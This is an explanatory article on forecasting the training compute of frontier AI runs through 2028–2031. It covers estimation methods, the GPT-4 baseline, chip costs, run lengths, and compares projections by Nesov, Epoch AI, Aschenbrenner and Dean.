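# How far frontier AI training compute can grow by 2028 to 2031

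## Training compute and the GPT-4 baseline

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is the standard measure of a training run's size because it combines the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. It is also a fair guide to what a model can do, because models trained with more compute have generally performed better. Forecasters usually express the size of training runs at the end of the decade as a multiple of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 20 trillion trillion operations, and a run of "1,000 times GPT-4" would take 1,000 times as many.

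### Operations, chips and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers that can have fractional parts. A training run's compute is its total number of FLOP. These totals are so large that people write them in scientific notation, where 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. FLOP/s, with the slash, measures a chip's speed in operations per second. People often confuse the two, partly because many write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed.

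Most large models are trained on graphics processing units (GPUs). Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) gives round figures for the peak speeds of three Nvidia chips: 0.3e15 FLOP/s for the A100 (used to train GPT-4), 1e15 for the H100, and 2.5e15 for the newer Blackwell.

Those speeds are for BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. FP8 uses 8 bits, which makes the numbers less precise but lets the chip process about twice as many per second. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, counts an FP8 operation the same as a BF16 one under the rules in *Estimation*. So a developer who moves a run to FP8 can nearly double its FLOP on the same chips in the same number of weeks. The extra operations do real training, at lower precision, but anyone comparing two runs needs to know which format each one used.

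Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). In *Largest AI Data Center* (2026), Epoch AI divides each chip's highest speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's FP8 speed. By Nesov's 16-bit (BF16) figures, a Blackwell is worth 2.5 H100s and an A100 about a third of one. Conversions at 8 and 16 bits don't always agree, which is one reason careful analysts can get different H100e counts for the same building.

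No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Epoch AI's documentation puts it at 30–50% for large training runs, and forecasters often assume 40%. But for a study of developers' research spending, Epoch AI assumed only 15–35% in the main stage of training and 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time generating text, which uses them less efficiently. Halving the assumed utilization halves the estimate of training compute.

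### Two ways to estimate a run

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders work it out. One way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds of training

Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI reported took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to 250 V100 chips running for ten days. A V100 has a peak speed of 125e12 FLOP/s, so at 30% utilization the training took about 8.1e21 FLOP.

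The other way counts the operations from the model itself:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameters afterward takes about 4 more. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count as active. Text used five times in training counts five times.

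Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good check on compute estimates because Meta published details of its training. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8e25 FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25. An estimate from hardware, using 16,000 H100s for about two months at 40% utilization, gives 3.3e25, which is within 15% of that figure. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can because that method doesn't require guessing utilization.

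When a developer reveals neither its hardware nor its model's size, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to the scores of models with known compute, then uses them to estimate the unknown model's compute. In Epoch AI's own tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores may relate to training compute differently.

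### How much compute GPT-4 took

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. The estimate comes from the hardware method and from secondhand reports. Nesov takes 24,000 A100s, a figure from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, and notes that other rumours run from 20,000 to 25,000. For large runs in general he assumes 40% utilization and three and a half months. Put together:

- 24,000 chips × 0.3e15 FLOP/s = 7.2e18 FLOP/s at peak
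- 7.2e18 × 40% = 2.9e18 FLOP/s in practice
- 2.9e18 × 9.2 million seconds (three and a half months) = about 2.65e25 FLOP

This is slightly more than the commonly quoted 2e25, which Nesov also uses. Small changes to the inputs close the gap. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) puts GPT-4's training time at 90 to 100 days. With 95 days and 36% utilization, the same chips produce 2.1e25, the figure on Epoch AI's list.

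With every input at its low end (20,000 chips, 30% utilization, 90 days), the estimate is 1.4e25 FLOP. With every input at its high end (25,000 chips, 50%, three and a half months), it is about 3.5e25. So if the reports are roughly right, 2e25 is good to within a factor of two. Epoch AI is more cautious. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" entry, a category whose 90% range extends a factor of 31 in each direction, although its list of models above 1e25 labels the same estimate "Low-precision". A factor of 31 seems far too wide for GPT-4. The estimate could still be wrong if the leaked chip count or dates are wrong, and there is no independent way to check those.

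Uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute hardly matters for forecasts, because a forecaster works out a future run in FLOP and then divides by 2e25, the estimate for GPT-4. If OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had taken 3e25 FLOP, a forecast of 2e28 FLOP would only change from 1,000 times GPT-4 to about 670 times. The multiple is best read as a unit of compute. An error in the estimate matters only when someone argues from the multiple to abilities, for instance that a run 100 times GPT-4 should bring as big a jump as some earlier factor of 100 did.

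GPT-4 seems to be the baseline mostly by convention. Its abilities are familiar, its size leaked when the sizes of many later models did not, and its training compute of 2e25 FLOP is easy to divide by. A rule of thumb that each new GPT generation took about 100 times the raw compute of the one before also encouraged people to measure future growth in GPT generations. Epoch AI describes 1e29 FLOP as 5,000 times GPT-4, and Lee uses the same unit for data centres, estimating that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-size runs a month in December 2025. The EU AI Act treats models above 1e25 FLOP, half of GPT-4's training compute, as posing possible "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

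### What developers use the chips for

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs and is trained to favour the kinds of attempts that score well. Inference is running the model to produce output, for example for a paying customer or a researcher. RL also requires inference, because the model has to generate its attempts before they can be scored.

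"Training compute" here means pretraining and RL compute combined. According to Epoch AI, most language models used to get about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in everything after it, so for years the distinction made no practical difference. That changed around September 2024 with the first reasoning models. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports xAI's statement that Grok 4 took ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. GPT-4 predates this shift, so a multiple of GPT-4's compute compares a run that was nearly all pretraining with runs in which pretraining may be a much smaller share.

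The total also leaves out the sizable experiments that come before the final run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, an RL researcher at Anthropic, calls these experiments essential before a developer commits to a long and costly pretraining run. They use the same chips as the final run, as does serving customers, so a developer with a huge number of chips can still have only modest capacity for any one run.

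### One run, one system, one fleet, the world

News stories and quite a few forecasts use "compute" for four different quantities. The compute of a training run is the total number of operations it performs, measured in FLOP. A training system is the set of connected chips that one run uses, and its compute is a speed, measured in FLOP per second. A developer's fleet is every AI chip it owns or rents, whatever the purpose or location. The world's stock is all the AI chips held by anyone.

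| Quantity | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | FLOP | GPT-4: about 2e25 |
| One training system | Chips or FLOP/s | GPT-4's: 24,000 A100s, about 7,200 H100e |
| A developer's fleet | H100e | OpenAI's at the end of 2025: very roughly 2 to 3 million |
| The world's stock | H100e | About 20 million, sold through 2025 |

The world figure comes from *Largest AI Data Center*. The OpenAI figure is that number multiplied by 10–15%, Epoch AI's estimate of the share of the world's working AI compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so it includes the errors in both numbers.

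Data center capacity also causes confusion, because it need not match any of the four. Lee calculates that the Atlanta site has the capacity to do around 70 GPT-4-size runs in the time GPT-4 took. A single run of 70 times GPT-4 would happen only if Microsoft or a tenant gave the entire site to one model for three months.

The quantities also grow at different speeds. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, as of November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the compute of the largest language-model runs has grown by a factor of 5 a year. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while if runs last longer or use a bigger share of the chips, but not indefinitely.

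### Better algorithms are not in the count

A multiple of GPT-4 counts raw operations. It gives no credit for better methods, which let a developer reach the same performance with fewer of them. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, put that improvement at about threefold a year in AXRP's *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview. His illustration was Andrej Karpathy's attempt to retrain GPT-2, a 2019 model, with modern techniques. Karpathy guessed that the original had cost around $100,000. His version cost about $700. (Some of that saving must come from cheaper computing, so it overstates the gain from algorithms alone.)

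If training methods became three times as efficient each year for six years, a run with GPT-4's compute would match one about 700 times larger that used the old methods. Forecasters who include these gains report "effective compute", which gives far higher multiples than raw compute for the same run, so the two kinds of figures shouldn't be compared. Raw compute can fall while models improve. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, because OpenAI focused on the stages after pretraining.

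### Where the public record stands

Epoch AI gives the growth rate of 5 times a year since 2020 a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The rate depends somewhat on which models are counted. Across all the AI models in its data since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year, most of it from higher spending and the rest from better hardware. An earlier Epoch AI study found growth of up to 9 times a year for notable language models between 2017 and 2024, because language models were catching up with the rest of AI until around mid-2020. After that, training compute for the largest ones grew about 5 times a year.

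The largest training run with a published estimate from Epoch AI is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4. The two releases were two years and four months apart, so compute grew by a factor of 4 a year between them, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

The Grok 4 figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that these estimates rely on public statements from xAI that are often vague. An H100 working for 246 million hours at its BF16 peak would do about 8.8e26 operations, so a total of 5e26 implies 57% utilization, which is above the normal range and especially high for a run with a lot of RL. At 40% utilization, the total would be 3.5e26, or 18 times GPT-4. Perhaps xAI did part of the work in FP8. The GPT-4.5 figure is even less certain. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4e25, while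 Nesov puts it at possibly 3e26, nearly five times as much.

No comparable figure exists for the closed flagship models of 2026. The best documented is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives many benchmark scores but no figure for training compute. OpenAI did describe it as its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Blackwell chips. The evidence is weakest for the length of the run, which Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts at 90 to 120 days without citing a source.

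If those numbers are right, 100,000 Blackwells at 40% utilization would do between 8e26 and 1e27 BF16 operations, or 40 to 50 times GPT-4's training compute. Training in FP8 could double that, while a long period of RL at low utilization would reduce it. If the compute used in the largest training run had grown 5 times a year since GPT-4's release, it would have reached about 270 times GPT-4's by September 2026. At 4 times a year, it would have reached about 120 times. So either Astra used much more compute than the reported chip count and dates suggest, or OpenAI's largest run has fallen behind the historical trend. Another developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing it.

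## From chips and dollars to a multiple of GPT-4

Any forecast of 1,000 or 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute requires someone to buy a certain number of chips. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculated that number and its cost. He measured how quickly the speed and cost of the leading training systems rose from 2022 to 2024 to 2026 and projected both to 2028, assuming three and a half months of training at 40% utilization for every system.

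### Four training systems

| System | Chips | Peak speed (BF16 FLOP/s) | Cost to build | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2e18 | Not given | 2e25 | 1 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1e20 | $4–5 billion | 3e26 | 15 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1e21 | $22–28 billion | 4e27 | 200 |
| 2028 (projected) | Not specified | 1.5e22 | $140 billion | 5e28 | 2,500 |

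The 2026 system is the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. Its 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells have a combined peak of 1e21 to 1.25e21 FLOP/s, enough for a run of about 4e27 FLOP. The same calculation for the 2024 system gives 3.7e26, so the 3e26 in the table is a little low.

Nesov puts the growth from 2022 to 2028 at about 2,000 times, which is the ratio of the two systems' speeds. Dividing 5e28 by 2e25 gives 2,500, because 2e25 is the usual estimate for GPT-4 and his assumptions give 2.65e25. Both figures describe the same 2028 system, and the difference is small next to the other uncertainties.

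The years in the table refer to the hardware, and the models trained on it come later. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, two of the site's eight buildings were running at the end of 2025, six by September 2026 and, by its estimate, all eight around November 1. A training run of three and a half months using the whole site therefore could not finish before mid-February 2027. On the same schedule, a system completed in late 2028 would produce a model in 2029.

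The table also shows how much compute each system could supply if a single training run used all of it. Astra reportedly used about 100,000 of Abilene's chips, so its estimated compute is 40 to 50 times GPT-4's rather than the 200 times possible with the whole system. A gap like this is normal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required.

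The costs cover the whole system, including buildings. A breakdown in the comments under *Slowdown After 2028* puts a 100,000-chip H100 system at about $49,000 per chip: $34,000 for the servers, $10,000 for networking and $5,000 for land, construction, power and cooling. These are the costs of building the system. If the 2028 system lasted four or five years, a training run of three and a half months would use 6–7% of its life, or $8–10 billion of the $140 billion, excluding electricity and staff. But the developer or its landlord has to raise the full $140 billion first.

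### Spending and price-performance

In Nesov's figures, peak speed rose about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. Developers could achieve that by spending more or by getting more speed for each dollar.

The second, price-performance, is easier to measure. The H100 system cost about $45,000 per 1e15 FLOP/s. A rack of 72 Blackwells cost about $4 million with its share of the building, or $55,000 per chip. Each Blackwell has a peak of 2.5e15 FLOP/s, so that is $22,000 per 1e15 FLOP/s. Price-performance doubled in two years, which is 1.42 times a year and close to the longer-run trend of 1.39 that Nesov takes from Epoch AI.

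Meanwhile, the cost of the largest system rose from about $4.5 billion in 2024 to about $25 billion in 2026, or 2.35 times a year. Multiplying 2.35 by 1.42 gives 3.3, which matches the yearly growth in speed over those two years. The four-year rate is higher, at 3.55, because speed grew about 3.7 times a year in the two years before. To explain that rate, spending would need to have grown about 2.5 times a year over the full four years. Spending accounts for most of the growth over either period.

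The choice of interval matters more as the projection gets longer. If system cost grows by a factor of 2.35 a year for two more years, it rises from $25 billion to about $140 billion in 2028, while a factor of 2.5 takes it to about $155 billion. The table's 2028 row is also slightly inconsistent. If price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, $140 billion buys about 1.25e22 FLOP/s, a sixth less than the 1.5e22 listed.

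If the cost keeps growing 2.35 times a year for another two years, a system in 2030 would cost about $770 billion. It could train a model with 25,000 to 35,000 times GPT-4's compute, depending on which of the two growth rates is used for its speed. Nesov considers the $140 billion cost in 2028 "borderline plausible" but thinks a $770 billion system probably won't be built unless AI has become far more capable by then.

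A commenter on the essay broke down the growth by factory output instead of budgets. Each year, chips get 1.35 times faster per square millimetre of silicon, the world makes 1.65 times as much silicon for AI chips, and the largest run's share of those chips grows 1.5 times. Multiplied together, these give growth of 3.3 times a year, nearly the same as the estimate from budgets. This version is a useful check because it makes clear that a single run's share of the world's chips can't keep rising by half every year.

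Price-performance also depends on who is buying. Nesov's costs include Nvidia's profit, and he estimates that at most about 60% of the cost of an H100 system was margin that a developer could avoid. A developer that avoided all of it would get two and a half times as much compute for the same money. Google, which designs its own chips, already has part of this advantage. But a developer can remove the margin only once, so the saving increases the amount of compute it can buy without changing the long-run growth rate.

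### Checking the inputs

Epoch AI estimates that the finished Abilene site has 1.02 million H100e, or about 1e21 FLOP/s in BF16, which is within 10% of Nesov's figure. But its cost estimate of $31.2 billion is well above the middle of his range. If that estimate is right and Nesov is right about the 2024 system, spending grew 2.6 times a year and price-performance improved only 1.2 times a year. At those rates, a 2028 system would cost about $215 billion.

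The two estimates may differ partly because they count different things. A later exchange in the comments under *Slowdown After 2028* gives a higher figure of $200 billion for a 5 GW project, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for the rest. It seems safer to treat $140 billion as the low end of the 2028 system's cost.

Three systems are few to estimate a growth rate from, and a larger sample gives a slower rate. Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to 57 leading AI supercomputers that came online between 2019 and early 2025. Speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and hardware cost by a factor of 1.9. If those trends continued, the leading system in mid-2030 would run at 2e22 FLOP/s and its hardware would cost $200 billion. Nesov's trend reaches nearly that speed in 2028 and about nine times that speed in 2030.

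Differences in the samples explain much of the disagreement. The 57 systems include government-owned ones, which grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for company-owned ones. The period also starts well before ChatGPT set off the current investment boom. More recent evidence is closer to Nesov's rate. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, although the data are noisy and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 5.1.

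Developers' budgets have also grown faster than 2.35 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, compute spending has grown 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times a year at OpenAI. Those totals include spending on serving customers, so spending on the largest training system may not be growing as quickly.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Even if the 2028 system is built exactly as projected, the multiple of GPT-4's training compute it delivers depends on how the developer uses it. Each row below changes only one assumption.

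| Assumption | Change in compute | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, 3.5 months, 40% utilization, one system | None | 2,500 |
| FP8 instead of BF16 | 2x | 5,000 |
| Six months instead of 3.5 | 1.7x | 4,300 |
| 30% utilization | 0.75x | 1,900 |
| 50% utilization | 1.25x | 3,100 |
| Two such systems joined in one run | 1.9x | 4,800 |

Training in FP8 for six months at 50% utilization on two systems gives about 20,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Two forecasters who agree about every chip in the 2028 system could therefore still publish multiples that differ by a factor of four or five, even if both count only one system.

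The FP8 row probably understates the change. According to Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, runs FP8 at 4.4 times the speed of BF16 rather than twice. Nesov assumes FP8 for even the largest future runs, but still arrives at a lower total for 2028. A Rubin system with a BF16 peak of 1.5e22 FLOP/s could reach 11,000 times GPT-4 in FP8. Useful work would increase by less than the number of operations, because the extra operations are less precise.

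Low utilization in reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, lowers the multiple. If a run spent half its time on pretraining at 40% utilization and half on RL at 15%, it would average 27.5%, and the 2028 system would deliver about 1,700 times GPT-4's training compute instead of 2,500 times.

FP8 and better utilization get more operations out of chips the developer already has, but extending the run to six months keeps the system from other work for another two and a half months. Linking a second system costs another $140 billion or more, unless the developer already owns one for another purpose.

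### Joining several sites

The last row of the table adds a second system, but a developer may need several sites just to reach a multiple of 2,500 with the first. The projected 2028 system equals about 15 million H100s in BF16. Epoch AI expects the largest site running at the start of 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents, about a quarter of what that system needs.

Training across distant sites looks feasible in theory. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a hypothetical run on 23 sites in the eastern United States, which together draw 10 GW and have a peak speed of 2e22 FLOP/s. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of text. The sites then exchange their proposed changes to the model's parameters, combine them, and move on to the next batch.

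Whether this works depends on how long the sites wait for each other. Processing a batch of 1.1 billion tokens takes about five seconds. The exchange between sites takes less than a quarter of a second over a 4,800 km fiber ring with enough capacity, so it lengthens the run by at most 5%, which is where the 1.9 in the table comes from. At 30% utilization, the 23 sites would do 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days, the same as Nesov's 2028 system. The network would cost about $410 million, or about 0.2% of the roughly $240 billion for the racks and data centers.

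Nobody has shown this at close to that scale. Epoch AI cites a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. More sites also mean more equipment that can fail and more permits to obtain, so Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses while they can get the power for them. Joining sites lets one run use a bigger share of a developer's chips but doesn't increase the total number of chips.

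### Why longer runs are a one-time gain

Lengthening a training run from three and a half months to six raises its compute by 70%. Getting another 70% from longer runs alone would take a run of more than ten months, and a third such increase would take nearly a year and a half. Developers have good reason to stop well before then because, as Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* argues, a run that goes on too long will lose to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms.

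The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish at time T. It buys its chips at the start of the run, time S, and the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. The total compute is then proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later increases the first term, because the chips are better, but reduces the second, because less time is left to use them. The product is largest when T − S = 1/g. In setting out the model, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* calculates that the longest sensible run is 42.6 months, using g = 0.281 a year for hardware alone.

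Better algorithms shorten this a lot. In its updated analysis, Epoch AI estimates that hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. As continuous rates, these are 0.30 and 1.10, so g is 1.40 and 1/g is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Epoch AI also finds that the training times of the largest language models have grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, compute could keep growing at its old rate only if developers added chips faster. Without longer runs, the historical growth of 5 times a year would fall to about 3.6 (5 divided by 1.4), almost exactly Nesov's 3.55. His projection already excludes growth from longer runs because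 he assumes every run lasts three and a half months.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* measures this more directly and gives a somewhat lower figure. The compute that frontier models' hardware could have supplied in a fixed one-year run grew by a factor of 3.2 a year, while the compute actually used grew by a factor of 4.8. The 3.2 estimate is based on only 19 models and has a 90% interval of 2.3 to 4.3.

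The 8.6-month limit is less strict than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that a developer uses the same chips throughout a run, but Epoch AI believes that developers could add new ones partway through with some engineering effort. The model also leaves out competition. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tests the model against real training runs. A reply to it defends the theory but accepts that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The reply's author still expects a limit of about a year to hold while hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. If progress slowed, g would fall and longer runs would make more sense.

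OpenAI may not be following the trend toward longer training runs. Epoch AI's figures imply runs of around seven months by September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra reportedly took 90 to 120 days, hardly longer than GPT-4. If that report is right, OpenAI could still get a one-time gain of two to three times in training compute from longer runs, though it may have decided they aren't worth the wait.

### The danger of extrapolating a growth rate

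A much quicker way to forecast training compute is to multiply GPT-4's compute by a constant factor for each year after its release in March 2023, without estimating chips or dollars. Small differences in that factor compound into very large differences in the forecast.

| Growth per year | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55x | 1,600 times GPT-4 | 20,000 times GPT-4 |
| 4x | 3,000 times GPT-4 | 50,000 times GPT-4 |
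| 5x | 11,000 times GPT-4 | 280,000 times GPT-4 |

Growth rates of 4 and 5 times a year are both within Epoch AI's interval for growth since 2020, so the historical data can't settle which row to use. The costs are more helpful. If price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.4 a year from Nesov's figure of $22,000 per 1e15 FLOP/s, and runs still last three and a half months in BF16, a system for 3,000 times GPT-4 at the end of 2028 would cost about $180 billion, not far from his own projection. On the same assumptions, a system at the end of 2030 would cost about $1.6 trillion for 50,000 times GPT-4 and nearly $9 trillion for 280,000 times.

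Longer runs and lower precision would help, but not enough to make the higher figures plausible. An 8.6-month run in FP8 needs about a fifth as many chips, which cuts the cost of a system for 50,000 times GPT-4's compute to around $320 billion. But the developer couldn't make the same changes again to keep up that growth in 2031.

The projection also depends on the starting point. If the reports about Astra are right, OpenAI's largest run is already well below the trend of fourfold annual growth from 2023. If compute instead grows fourfold a year from Astra, at 45 times GPT-4, it reaches about 1,100 times GPT-4 at the end of 2028 and 18,000 times at the end of 2030. Both figures are a bit over a third of what the trend from 2023 gives.

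## The main published projections compared

Nesov's essay is one of several projections of training compute. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated the growth of training clusters to 2030 in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. That August, Epoch AI calculated the largest training run that the supply of power, chips and data would allow. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated the computing power behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Later in 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated the historical trend in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Nesov revised his own figures around the end of that year.

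| Projection | Made | Target year | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 2030 | 2e29 | 10,000 | Trend in cluster size | Power |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | 2030 | 2e29 | 10,000 | Ceiling for each input | Power, then chips |
| Dean | April 2025 | March 2027 | 2e28 | 1,000 | World chips × leader's share × share used for training | Chip packaging and memory |
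| Epoch AI | 2025 | 2030 | 1e29 | 5,000 | Trend in training compute | Investment |
| Nesov, original | 2025 | 2028 | 5e28 | 2,500 | Trend in system cost and speed | Funding |
| Nesov, revised | Around end of 2025 | 2029–2031 | 4e28 to 2e29 | 2,000–10,000 | Expected training systems | Funding |

Two of these figures are converted from projections stated in other terms. Aschenbrenner projected the size of clusters, so the 2e29 in his row assumes that the largest training run grows as fast as the largest cluster. Nesov gave his revised figure as a multiple of the training compute of the models then deployed.

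### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

For its 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each input would permit in 2030. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

| Input | Supply for one run | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 | 500–15,000 |
| Power, many sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1,000–100,000 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 1e29 to 5e30 | 5,000–250,000 |
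| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,000–10 million |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3e30 to 1e32 | 150,000–5 million |

Epoch AI's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 MW. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips in 2030 to be four times as energy-efficient, FP8 to double the operations per watt, and runs to last three times as long. With these changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or 6 GW.

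It then compared this with the likely supply. US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024 and might have 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 GW.

Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30–100% a year and that one training run could use about 26% of the world's stock. Its median estimate was that a single run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP. Its range for data is wide mainly because nobody knows how much images and video can substitute for text.

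Latency limits training compute because a model has to process batches of text one after another, and signals need a minimum time to pass through each layer and between chips. Larger models have more layers and need more batches. Epoch AI calculated a limit of about 7e30 FLOP for a nine-month run with 60 million tokens per batch, which is 35 times its projected run for 2030. Latency is therefore very unlikely to limit training runs this decade.

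Epoch AI combined these inputs and concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible. Such a run would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI did not predict that anyone would attempt one, and it mostly did not analyze willingness to pay.

The chip estimate has held up well. Its median of 100 million H100 equivalents for one training run implies a world stock of roughly 385 million. Epoch AI later counted about 20 million sold through 2025, so the stock would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 a year to reach 385 million by the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimated that it was growing faster than that in 2025, by a factor of 2.3 a year.

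The assumption about run length looks much weaker. In a note to the 2024 report, Epoch AI says that a 5 GW campus would reach 2e29 FLOP only if the run lasted more than 300 days. A 100-day run would reach about 7e28 FLOP, or 3,500 times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-6 Astra's training run reportedly took 90 to 120 days.

### Extending the trend to 2030

For *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI used a simpler method: it assumed that training compute, which has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, would keep growing at that rate unless something clearly prevented it. It looked for obstacles in chips, power, data and investment, and found none that seemed decisive. Investment was the largest uncertainty, because developers will pay for bigger runs only while they expect to earn the money back.

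Epoch AI states its projection in two ways that don't agree well. One is 1e29 FLOP, or 5,000 times GPT-4's training compute. The other is 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP, which would make the second figure 5e29 FLOP, or 25,000 times GPT-4's compute.

The lower figure is easier to believe. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run in 2025 occupied about 2.5% of the world's AI chips. If the compute used in a run grew by a factor of 4 a year and the stock of chips by 2.3, a single run would occupy about 40% of the world's chips after five years. At a factor of 4.5 it would occupy about 70%, and at 5 it would need more chips than exist. Training at lower precision could ease this constraint somewhat. But growing from Grok 4 to 1e29 FLOP over five years requires a factor of only 2.9 a year, which would bring the share to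 about 8%.

Epoch AI also expects the largest runs of 2030 to need about 10 GW. In 2024 it thought 6 GW would be enough for 2e29 FLOP, partly because it expected much longer runs. By 2025 it was citing reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months, and it doubted they would get much longer.

### Aschenbrenner's ladder of clusters

Aschenbrenner started from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and made it ten times larger every two years, or 3.2 times a year.

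| Year | H100e | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

He calls these calculations rough. At 40% utilization in BF16, 100 million H100s would do about 3.7e29 FLOP in three and a half months, or 18,000 times GPT-4's training compute. That multiple is nearly twice the one implied by the ladder, mostly because he rounds GPT-4's cluster up to 10,000 H100e.

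Aschenbrenner expected power to be the tightest constraint. The last cluster in his projection would need 100 GW, more than a fifth of US electricity production, but he argued that natural gas could supply it. He estimated that this would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year. Building enough generators would be harder and cost about $100 billion. He blamed permits and climate commitments for most of the remaining difficulty.

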